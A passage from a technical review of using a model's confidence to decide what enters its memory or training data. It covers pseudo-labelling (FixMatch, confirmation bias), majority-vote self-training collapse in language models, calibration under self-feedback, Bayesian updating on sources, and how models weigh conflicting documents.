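The gains on SVAMP and ASDiv are statistically clear, but the second attempt is a weak control. On ASDiv its effect was exactly zero, with a confidence interval of zero width, which suggests that the model repeated its first answer. A more informative control retrieved memories for every problem and always used the result. It scored 72.3% on SVAMP, worse than having no memory, and 79.2% on ASDiv. In the same comparison, a selective version of the system scored 77.8% and 81.2%.

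Most of the benefit on these two sets came from choosing when to consult the memory and which entries to use. The confidence check on the second answer made no difference on SVAMP and lowered accuracy by one percentage point on ASDiv. But on MultiArith, consulting memory whenever the model was unsure lowered accuracy by 8.9 points, and adding the check raised it by 9.3 points. Confidence also separated helpful from harmful uses of memory better for some kinds of memory than for others. For rules, the AUROC was 0.79 to 0.85, but for worked examples on MultiArith it was 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

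The system had a smaller effect on 900 simulated shopping tasks. Compared with having no memory, it turned 14 failures into successes and caused at most one new failure. A simpler system without the confidence check helped on 31 tasks and did harm on 7. The check removed nearly all the harm but also more than half of the benefit.

These results don't show that confidence can be used to decide what to store. The researchers built the collection from training data and fixed its contents before the test, so a wrong decision could spoil one answer but couldn't add anything false to memory. The system did remove entries during an earlier stage with labelled problems, but it chose them by their measured effect on accuracy, not by the model's confidence.

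### Mixing confidence with usefulness

Some admission rules combine confidence with other criteria. Chen and colleagues list five for A-MAC, a memory system from 2026: future usefulness, factual confidence, novelty, recency and content type. Zhang and Li say A-MAC measures only usefulness, so they apply their objection about Alice's graduation date to it too. Their objection is too strong if factual confidence is one of the criteria, but it does apply to the other four.

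How a rule combines its criteria matters as much as which criteria it uses. Suppose a rule averages five scores and admits any claim that averages 0.7 or above. A claim that scores 0.2 on confidence and 0.9 on everything else averages 0.76, so it is admitted. The rule would reject this claim if it first required a minimum confidence and used the other criteria only to choose among the claims that pass. The minimum matters most for claims that look useful, because the agent is likely to retrieve them often.

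## Confidence gates on a model's training data

Researchers have used a model's confidence to choose its training data since the 1960s. The classic procedure is self-training, which Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) survey in *Self-Training*. A classifier learns from a small set of labelled examples, then predicts labels for a large unlabelled set. Predictions whose confidence passes a threshold become pseudo-labels, which are added to the real labels for the next round of training. The cycle repeats until no more examples pass.

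This is a confidence gate on the weights. Amini and colleagues explain that a low threshold admits more wrong labels, while a very high one relies too much on the confidence score, which may be biased because the classifier has seen so few real labels. The best threshold can also change from one round to the next.

### FixMatch

The clearest measurements of such a gate come from image classification. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, make two versions of each unlabelled image, one slightly shifted or flipped and one heavily distorted. If the model gives some class a probability of at least 0.95 on the first version, that class becomes the pseudo-label, and the model trains to predict it for the distorted version. For a batch of $n$ unlabelled images, the loss is

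$$\ell_u = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}(\max q_b \ge \tau)\,\log p(\hat y_b \mid \text{distorted image } b)$$

Here $q_b$ is the model's prediction for the first version, $\hat y_b$ is its most probable class and $\tau$ is the threshold. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is the gate, since it sets the loss to zero for every image on which the model's confidence is below the threshold. Every batch also includes labelled images for the model to train on, one for every seven unlabelled images.

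Sohn and colleagues trained a separate model at each of eight thresholds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using only 250 real labels. They measured the gate's performance at the end of training. They use "impurity" to mean the share of admitted labels that were wrong.

| Threshold | Images discarded | Admitted error rate | Error rate on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
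| 0.50 | 0% | 5.40% | 5.87% |
| 0.75 | 0.18% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
| 0.85 | 0.69% | 4.32% | 5.12% |
| 0.90 | 0.79% | 3.85% | 4.90% |
| 0.95 | 1.87% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.97 | 3.65% | 2.30% | 5.00% |
| 0.99 | 7.86% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

(The paper describes its "mask rate" as the images left out, but its formula counts the images kept, so the discarded share is the remainder.)

Raising the confidence threshold from 0.25 to 0.95 nearly halved the error rate among the admitted pseudo-labels and reduced test errors by about a quarter. Above 0.95, the pseudo-labels became even more accurate, but the test results did not improve. Differences this small, from one set of 250 labels, could easily be chance.

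If the model is wrong about as often on the unlabelled images as on the test images, about 70% of its errors passed the 0.95 threshold and just under 40% passed 0.99. The error rate among the admitted examples was low mainly because 95% of the candidates were correct before filtering.

How well a strict threshold worked also depended on the rest of the method. When Sohn and colleagues replaced the heavy distortion with the slight one, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. The choice of labelled images mattered too. With one labelled image per class, median accuracy was 78% when those images were typical of their class and 10% when they were outliers.

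### Confirmation bias

A model that trains on its own wrong predictions becomes more confident in them and harder to correct. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) studies this effect, called confirmation bias. Hard pseudo-labels contribute to it because training treats an image's predicted label as certain, even when the model's confidence barely passes a threshold of 0.95.

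Arazo and colleagues used no threshold. Their network stored its predicted probabilities for every unlabelled image and trained on them in the next pass through the data, with an extra term in the loss that favoured confident predictions. To track the bias, they measured how certain the network was about the $M$ images it currently got wrong:

$$r = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p_c(x_m)$$

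where $p_c(x_m)$ is the probability of class $c$ for image $x_m$, and $C$ is the number of classes. The value is lowest when the network spreads its probability evenly, and it rises as the probability concentrates on one class. Without countermeasures, it rose sharply during training.

Two changes reduced the bias. One was mixup, which discourages extreme confidence by training the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. The other was to include at least 16 images with real labels in every batch of 100. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10.

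| | 500 real labels | 4,000 real labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels only | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| With 16 real labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| With mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| With both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

With 500 labels, an ordinary batch contains only about one image with a real label, so the network learns mostly from its own predictions. A similar network trained on only the 500 labelled images misclassified 43.6% of the test images. That network had stronger data augmentation, so the comparison isn't exact, but using pseudo-labels without safeguards may well have been worse than using none.

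### Rewarding the majority answer

Language models can learn from their own answers without real labels. The most common method samples several answers to a problem and treats the most frequent one as correct. Each response that gave this answer earns a reward of 1, and every other response earns 0. Other methods reward certainty directly, using measures such as how far the next-token distributions are from uniform (self-certainty), low entropy, or the probability of the whole response. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that all these methods sharpen the model's existing preferences.

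For the majority reward, the effect of one full update follows from the formula for the best policy, which multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Let $p$ be the total probability of the responses that end in the majority answer. Their reward is 1, so before rescaling they have a total weight of $pe^{1/\beta}$. All other responses have a reward of 0 and keep their total weight of $1-p$. Dividing by the sum gives

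$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not that answer is true.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 40% and the right answer 35%, with a few other answers sharing the rest. With $\beta = 1$, the wrong answer's probability rises to 64% after one full update, 83% after two and 93% after three. By then the right answer's probability has fallen to 4%, although the model has received no new evidence.

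### The convergence theorem

He et al. prove that repeating this process drives $p$ to 1, so in the limit the model always gives the initial majority answer. The responses that lead to that answer keep their original relative probabilities.

The proof needs two assumptions:

1. The majority answer never changes. This is plausible with a very large number of samples, but with eight samples a close rival can win a vote by chance.
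2. Every update makes enough progress. The theorem's main statement asks only that $p$ rises each time, which isn't sufficient, since a probability that goes from 40% to 50%, 55%, 57.5% and so on never passes 60%. The appendix uses a stronger condition, that each update covers at least a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the distance to the best policy.

Under the stronger condition, the probability left for all other answers eventually shrinks at each update by a factor of about

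$$1 - \eta\,(1 - e^{-1/\beta})$$

or less. If every update goes all the way, $\eta$ is 1 and the factor is $e^{-1/\beta}$, the rate in the theorem. With $\beta = 1$ that is 0.37. If each update goes a tenth of the way, the factor is 0.94, so convergence is much slower but still happens.

The theorem also applies to a penalty for change from the latest version of the model at every step, whereas training normally penalizes change from the original model. With the normal penalty and $\beta = 1$, the wrong answer in the example would stop at 64%, however long training lasted. This is little protection in practice, because the penalties people use are far weaker. He et al. tried $\beta = 0.005$, which makes the multiplier $e^{200}$, so the model can become nearly certain of the wrong answer even when the penalty is measured from the original model. This penalty delayed collapse by only about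 40 steps, and their default runs had no penalty.

On four mathematics problems, with 1,024 samples at each step, the share of the majority answer rose as predicted, from between 7% and 15% at the start to at least 98.5% by step 50. The majority answer never changed. The paper offers only a proof sketch for rewards other than majority voting, and the sketch doesn't cover self-certainty.

### Early gains and later collapse

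In the main experiments, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested on three sets of competition problems. At first, training on the majority answer matched or beat training on the true answers. Later, agreement kept rising while accuracy fell.

He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of samples for five kinds of reward. Training eventually degraded under nearly every setting. Training on majority votes collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per problem, but lasted for a whole pass through the data with eight or fewer. Even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes.

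The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy produced repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and self-certainty.

The paper's word "inevitable" is too strong, because there were exceptions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning stayed stable throughout its run, while the base model Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. A short training run without labels could therefore help an operator judge how well a model's confidence matches its knowledge.

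The theorem doesn't fully explain the collapse. If every majority answer stayed the same, problems with a right majority would end up at 100% correct. In the collapsed runs, almost every response agreed with the majority and was wrong, so many majorities must have changed from right to wrong, which violates the first assumption. This probably happened because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update on one problem changes its answers to others. If the model gives the same answer to every problem, its responses always agree with the majority.

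Sharpening is easier to see when a model is trained on one problem at a time. He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding high average log-probability instead of agreement with a majority vote. In 22 runs, training only strengthened the model's preference for the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. In the other three, the model's most probable answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

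### Independent tests

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested majority voting and self-certainty on Qwen and Llama models, with 1,024 training problems. With majority voting, only a Qwen model with extra mathematical pre-training made lasting gains, in mathematics and science. A general Qwen model improved on science for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

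Self-certainty collapsed in every setting Rahman et al. tested, although it was among the most stable rewards in the comparison by He et al. Training length may explain part of the difference. He et al. tuned the settings for each reward and trained for one pass of roughly 270 steps, while Rahman et al. trained for longer.

Majority voting had failed on a small Llama base model, but it improved the model after supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. Fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect. The improvement was larger when the model was pre-trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before being fine-tuned on the reasoning.

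Rahman and colleagues also took a set of 2,048 training problems and replaced some of the correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, the kind of error an agreement gate would be most likely to admit. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most models performed about as well on the tests as with clean labels. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong labels on mathematics and science, while Llama models did noticeably worse at 50%.

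This is encouraging for a gate if only a few per cent of the answers it admits are wrong, but the tests measured general reasoning skill, not whether the model had learned the false answers. Llama's training reward on mathematics was almost the same whatever the share of wrong labels, which suggests that it learned the false answers about as easily as the true ones.

### When training on its own answers helped

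Small training sets avoided the collapse. He et al. trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. The results for 128 and 512 problems were the same across three random selections of problems. Training on 32 problems also changed the model least, with a final KL divergence from the original of 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems.

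Training on just the 40 problems of one competition set, without their answers, improved accuracy on those problems and on a different competition.

Even wrong answers could help. In one run, He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, the majority answer was still wrong on all 32 and the votes were converging, but accuracy on two sets of competition problems had improved.

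In a smaller test, the model was trained on each of six problems where its most confident response was usually wrong. Its answers to two other problems then changed from wrong to right. But these two were a favourable choice, because they were the same two whose answers had been corrected in the 25 single-problem runs, and the model's most confident response to them was already usually correct.

A reward based on self-checking also lasted longer. He et al. had a model solve arithmetic puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target, then verify its own solutions. The accuracy of its checks fell until about step 200 but then recovered, and the share of truly correct solutions kept rising. The base model succeeded with only one of two verification prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both. Checking a solution to such a puzzle is much easier than finding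 one, but checking a fact is usually not much easier than recalling it.

### Reinforcement learning from self-feedback

Confidence rewards don't always damage calibration. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) generate ten responses to each question, one from each of the ten most probable first tokens. They rank the responses by the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens, averaged over the positions in the answer. They then treat the higher-ranked response in each pair as the preferred one, as if a person had chosen it.

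One version trains a reward model on these preferences, then uses PPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train the language model on the reward model's scores. The other trains the language model directly on the preference pairs with DPO.

| Model and test | Accuracy, before → after PPO | ECE, before | ECE, after PPO | ECE, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, common sense | 54.5% → 61.1% | 0.251 | 0.196 | 0.309 |
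| Gemma 2 2B, easy science | 97.0% → 97.0% | 0.161 | 0.051 | 0.188 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiArith | 79.4% → 78.1% | 0.208 | 0.184 | 0.251 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 53.7% → 58.6% | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.382 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.1% → 98.8% | 0.074 | 0.078 | 0.105 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6% → 88.1% | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.174 |

MultiArith and GSM8K are sets of arithmetic word problems. With PPO, calibration improved in four of the six comparisons, though only slightly in one of those four. With DPO, it improved in one.

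The largest gain, Gemma's on the easy science questions, is what sharpening would produce in an underconfident model. Gemma got only 3% of these questions wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.03 of its original ECE of 0.161. The rest must be underconfidence, and raising the model's confidence brought it closer to its accuracy. Phi-2's improvement probably came mostly from higher accuracy. If Phi-2 was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose by about a percentage point rather than falling.

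Sharpening doesn't fully explain these results. Qwen's calibration on MultiArith improved although its accuracy fell, and in one published example the probability of a wrong answer dropped from 0.993 to 0.712. The method ranks the original model's responses only once, not again as the model changes, which may prevent the runaway growth in confidence that occurs with a majority reward. van Niekerk and colleagues still warn that it may reinforce confident errors that come from gaps in the model's knowledge, and they recommend it for refining reasoning rather than acquiring facts.

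### How sharpening can raise accuracy

These gains are compatible with sharpening because a model can prefer the right answer without giving it every time. Suppose there are 100 problems. On 60 of them, the model gives the right answer with 60% probability. On the other 40, it gives the right answer with 20% probability and one particular wrong answer with 50%. Now suppose training completely sharpens the model's distribution over answers to each problem.

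| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 60 problems | 60% | 100% |
| Right on the 40 problems | 20% | 0% |
| Right overall | 44% | 60% |
| Most common answers with agreement above 0.9 | none | all 100, of which 40 are wrong |

Accuracy rises by 16 points, but the model has learned nothing beyond its own majority vote. Before training, a gate with an agreement threshold of 0.55 would have separated the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly. After training, every answer has an agreement of 1, so no threshold can separate them.

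The same reasoning applies to the gains from training on wrong answers. Training on one problem can make the model more decisive on others, including those where it already leans towards the right answer. It may also teach a base model to finish its solutions in the required format. He et al. cite earlier work that attributes the early gains partly to formatting, and a model could learn the format from a wrong answer too.

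### From a confidence reward to a hard gate

A hard gate limits which examples the model trains on, whereas with a confidence reward the model trains on all of them but is pushed harder towards some responses than others. FixMatch uses a hard gate, but none of these language-model experiments put a confidence threshold on the training data, so their findings apply only partly to hard gates.

A hard gate and a majority reward both reinforce a wrong answer that has 95% of the votes, but the gate does better when the model is unsure of its wrong answer. A gate with a threshold of 0.7 would have rejected the wrong answer in the earlier example, which started at 40%. This protection may not last, since training on other claims can still raise the model's confidence in the wrong answer. In FixMatch, few images passed the threshold early in training, but 98% passed by the end. If the system rescores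 old candidates after each update and keeps the same threshold, claims it once rejected may pass without any new evidence.

Scoring each candidate only once, before training, would break this loop, but would not by itself make training safe. In a test by He and colleagues, a model was trained for 1,024 updates on a single round of votes on 1,024 problems. Agreement reached 100%, and accuracy on all three sets of competition problems fell to zero. The test was deliberately extreme and used no threshold. The fixed wrong labels in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues did far less harm. The number of updates and the mix of right and wrong labels both seem to matter.

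A system that keeps learning will soon go beyond 128 examples, so the stability of small training sets is also of limited use. Mixing real labels into every batch, as FixMatch and the better versions of pseudo-labelling did in image classification, looks more useful. The majority-vote runs had no real labels. An operator could mix in verified claims in the same way, much as verified records helped keep a self-written memory store accurate. The image results suggest that this would reduce confirmation bias, but the language-model experiments did not test it.

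The purpose of the training also matters. Accuracy on other problems rose after the run that trained on 32 wrong majority answers, so the run succeeded if the aim was better reasoning. It would have failed if the aim had been to teach the model the answers to those 32 problems, because the model would have learned 32 wrong answers.

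## True claims the model finds improbable

Training on its own answers can't teach a model a fact it has never encountered. Such facts have to come from outside, and the model's confidence can then mean two different things.

Suppose a company moves its head office from Leeds to Hull after a model's training data ends, and an assistant using that model reads about the move. Software could measure the model's confidence in its own answer to "Where is the head office?", which might be 97% for Leeds. It could also measure the probability the model assigns to the claim about the move, which might be 2%. A gate that used the second number as its confidence score would discard a true and useful fact.

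A low probability may not mean that a claim conflicts with what the model has learned. A model with no information about a village might spread probability over a thousand possible populations and give the right one 0.1%. A filter that accepts only high-probability claims would mostly admit claims the model doesn't need to learn.

### Updating on a source

The gate should use the probability of the claim after taking the source into account. Suppose the source would report the move to Hull with probability 0.95 if it had happened, and with probability 0.005 if it hadn't. The second figure is so low because a source that is wrong 5% of the time can be wrong in many ways. If it could equally well have named any of ten wrong towns, each has a probability of 0.5%. For a starting probability $p$, Bayes' rule gives

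$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{report}) = \frac{0.95\,p}{0.95\,p + 0.005\,(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.02$, the result is about 80%. If the 2% was calibrated, a gate that used only the starting value would block about 80 true claims for every 20 false ones.

If the model is instead overconfident about Leeds and gives Hull only 0.01%, the same report raises Hull's probability to about 2%, and almost any gate would reject the claim. Miscalibration can therefore make a gate reject true claims as well as accept false ones. Sharpening raises the probability of the model's top answer and lowers that of every other answer.

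| Starting probability | After one report | After two independent reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 16% | 97% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 78% |

The result also depends on how likely the source is to make this particular error. If that probability is 0.05, perhaps because a rumour about Hull is going around, one report raises the probability of the claim from 2% to only 28%.

### ClashEval

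Language models do something like this weighing when they answer from a document. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each model answered from memory, then answered again with a document that contained either the right answer or an altered one. Among the models that gave access to token probabilities, a model was less likely to adopt the document's answer when its own first answer was more probable. A 10-percentage-point increase in the first answer's probability went with a drop of 1 to 4.5 points in how often the model adopted the document's answer, depending on the subject.

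Whether the model adopted the document's claim also depended on how far the claim was from the truth. In one example, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of a psychiatric drug as 20 mg, when the reference answer was 30 mg. It adopted 30 mg when the document gave that dose, but it also adopted 45 mg, a moderate error. When the document gave a wildly wrong dose (3, 12 or 300 mg), the implausibility helped the model reject it and keep its own answer.

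Wu and colleagues then tried a rule that compares two confidences, the average token probability of the answer without the document and with it, and keeps the answer that scores higher. Answers given with a document tend to have very high probabilities, so a second version compares percentile ranks instead. The table shows the effect of the second version when exactly one of the two sources was right. (It doubles the published rates, which appear to be shares of all cases, half of them with a right document.)

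| Model | Wrong documents followed | Right documents rejected for the model's own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% → 21% | 4% → 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% → 22% | 6% → 29% |
| Llama-3 | 53% → 22% | 4% → 38% |

Accuracy rose by 14 to 16 points, but only because half of the documents were wrong. If 95% had been right, GPT-4o's rule would have blocked about 20 more false claims in every 1,000 conflicts but also rejected about 120 more true ones. The rule uses two confidences. Neither is the probability the model gave the document's claim before reading it, and neither accounts for the source.

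### Newer models

Some newer models are still less likely to accept a false claim about a familiar subject. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models false sentences about 450 subjects, mostly creative works, and measured each subject's familiarity by Wikipedia page views rather than token probabilities. When the false sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 adopted it 99% and 98% of the time. When they answered first and then saw the sentence as a new source that disagreed, they adopted it 95% of the time for the least familiar subjects, but only 72% and 71% of the time for the most familiar. Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted it about 95% of the time even for the most familiar subjects.

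Instructions had a larger effect than familiarity. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, adoption fell to 6% for GPT-5.5 and 8% for Claude. Every added sentence was false, so these results can't be used to estimate how many true sentences the models would reject in the same way.

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, tested both kinds of mistake. They paired questions about dated events with a true passage and a false one, and compared an ordinary prompt with one that told the model to check the passage's reliability, then answer from it or abstain. These are the results for GPT-5.1:

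| | Ordinary prompt | Told to check |
|---|---|---|
| Events before training ended: false answer adopted | 42.7% | 74.8% |
| Events before training ended: right answer from true passage | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| Events after training ended: false answer adopted | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| Events after training ended: right answer from true passage | 86.9% | 78.0% |

When asked about recent events with the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.1 took its answer from false passages about as often as from true ones. Without a passage, the models in the study could answer only 1.3% to 10% of these questions, so they knew almost nothing that could help them tell a true report from a false one. A learning system has the most to gain in these cases. *RealFactBench* (2025) likewise found that models were much worse at fact-checking claims more recent than their training data.

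Prompting GPT-5.1 to check the passage, without giving it anything to check against, made it worse on older events. It gave fewer right answers on true passages and more false answers overall. Nearly all of the lost right answers became abstentions. The increase in false answers probably came from another part of the same prompt, which gave the passage priority over the model's knowledge. OpenAI's o4-mini, also told to check, was asked which caucus two members of Congress had tried to form in 2021. It declined to answer when the passage correctly named the America First Caucus, but accepted "Freedom First Caucus" from the false passage.

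### Why the size of a disagreement doesn't settle it

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) shows why a gate can't use the size of the conflict between the model and a source to decide which is right. A common measure of conflict compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the source document, and it has the same value whichever of the two is right. In the paper's test of Llama-3.1-8B with wrong documents, the measure averaged 0.375 when the model could answer correctly on its own and 0.367 when it couldn't.

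They propose using separate evidence about the model's knowledge and an explicit estimate $\pi$ of how often documents are right. If a classifier learned from data in which a share $\pi_0$ of documents were right, the correction for a new setting is

$$\operatorname{logit} P' = \operatorname{logit} P + \operatorname{logit}\pi - \operatorname{logit}\pi_0$$

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. A document's answer that scored 40% when a quarter of documents were right would score 86% when three quarters were.

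The system did better than existing methods on its own benchmark, but its probabilities did not transfer well to other questions. On ClashEval's questions, with Llama-3.1-8B, it gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. On questions about housing law, where the model knew little, the Qwen version did worse than just reading the document. An operator would need to know how reliable each kind of source is, which the model's confidence doesn't show.

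### Surprise as a reason to write

Some memory designs do the opposite of a confidence gate and write more when the input is surprising. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, attach a small neural network $M$ to a language model as a memory, and its weights change while the model reads. The model turns each piece of input into a key $k_t$, which serves as a label for looking something up, and a value $v_t$, which is what the memory should return for that key. The memory's error is

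$$\ell(M_{t-1};x_t) = \lVert M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t\rVert^2$$

Surprise is the gradient $g_t$ of this error, which gives the direction and size of the change in the memory's weights that would reduce it fastest. (The paper describes it as a gradient with respect to the input, but the update needs the gradient with respect to the weights.) The memory then changes as follows:

$$M_t = (1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1} + S_t, \qquad\text{where}\quad S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t g_t$$

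Here $\theta_t$ sets the weight of the new surprise, and $\eta_t$ sets how much earlier surprise carries over, so that the memory also records what follows a surprising event. The last factor, $\alpha_t$, controls forgetting.

These formulas do not depend on whether the input is true. For example, if the memory is a single number $m$ and the key is 1, the gradient is $2(m - v)$. If the memory holds the correct year for Alice's graduation, 2012, and the text gives 2015, the gradient is −6. If the memory holds 2015 and the text gives the correct year, the gradient is +6. The surprise is equally large in both cases, and with $\theta = 0.25$ and no carry-over or forgetting, the memory moves halfway towards the year in the text.

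The model computes $\eta_t$, $\theta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ from the input, so training could in principle teach it to write less to memory when a text looks unreliable. But Behrouz and colleagues tested it on language modelling, common-sense questions, finding facts in very long texts, DNA and time series, not on resisting false claims. Errors in such a memory may be short-lived. *ATLAS* (2025), which presents a later design that measures surprise over a stretch of text instead of the latest input, notes that typically nothing learned this way carries over once the memory is cleared.

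Training a model's main weights on surprising claims does more lasting damage than training them on expected ones, even if the claims are true. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, ranging from true facts to scrambled words. After learning a text that linked joy with the colour vermilion, a model also suggested vermilion as the colour of polluted water. This spillover was common when the model gave the key word a probability below about 0.001 before training, and rare above that. Two remedies, adding intermediate steps to the text and discarding the largest weight changes, reduced the spillover by 50 to 95% while the model still learned the text. An improbable claim with a good source may therefore be safer in an external memory than in the weights.

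### What a gate loses by discarding

The best measurements of this loss come from image classifiers that train on their own confident predictions, as FixMatch does. In *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the images that FixMatch's confidence threshold rejects with those it accepts. They divided each image's distance to the centre of its own class by its distance to the nearest other class, so a value of 1 means the image lies on the border. The median was 0.985 for rejected images and 0.425 for accepted ones. The threshold was discarding the images that could best teach the classifier where one class ends and another begins.

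They then trained a second network to choose useful rejected examples and correct their labels. The table gives error rates for two threshold-based methods on photographs in 100 classes, with one real label per class.

| Treatment of rejected images | FreeMatch | RegMixMatch |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 38.1% | 39.6% |
| Choose useful ones and correct their labels | 34.9% | 38.0% |
| Choose at random and correct their labels | 36.6% | 40.3% |
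| Choose useful ones but keep the original labels | 38.3% | 44.5% |

Choosing and correcting lowered the error rate in all 30 comparisons, by 1.49 points on average, although many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. In a test with a third method, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 raised accuracy on border images only from 33.3% to 34.2%, while the full procedure raised it to 46.1%.

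The rejected labels in these experiments were the classifier's own guesses, so rejecting them was right. The harm came from discarding the images too. When a claim comes from a source, the source supplies the label, which may already be right. A gate that rejects the claim can then lose a correct answer as well, as ConsistencyGate did when it rejected true facts from long conversations.

### Holding claims for a later check

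A gate can hold a rejected claim until more evidence arrives instead of deleting it, which answers much of the objection. For example, the overconfident model gives the move to Hull a probability of 0.01%, and one report raises that to 2%. If the system then discards the claim, the next report starts from 0.01% again, so the gate could reject the same true claim indefinitely. Keeping the claim at its updated probability allows a second independent report to raise it to 78%.

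Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, built an agent memory along these lines. It keeps several candidate conclusions about the same thing, each with its own probability, and shows them all to the agent. When an observation supports a candidate with strength $\Delta$, the new probability is

$$p' = 1 - (1-p)(1-\Delta)$$

with a ceiling of 0.99. The system had the best average results on two benchmarks, one of long conversations and one of simulated household tasks. These scores measure how well the agent answers and acts, not how many improbable truths the memory saves.

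The formula treats every observation as independent. A claim that starts at 2% rises to 89% after ten weak pieces of support, each with a strength of 0.2, even if all ten repeat the same rumour. A holding area therefore needs to record where each report came from and count copies only once.

Held claims also need to stay out of ordinary retrieval, since most of the models in Kwon's tests treated a memory marked "reportedly" much like a plain fact. A person, or software with access to other sources, then has to check the claims. The updated probability can help decide which to check first, because a claim at 80% is more likely to be worth looking up than one at 2%. Some claims will never have a second source. Alice may be the only person who ever mentions her graduation year, in which case a system that waits for confirmation will never use it.
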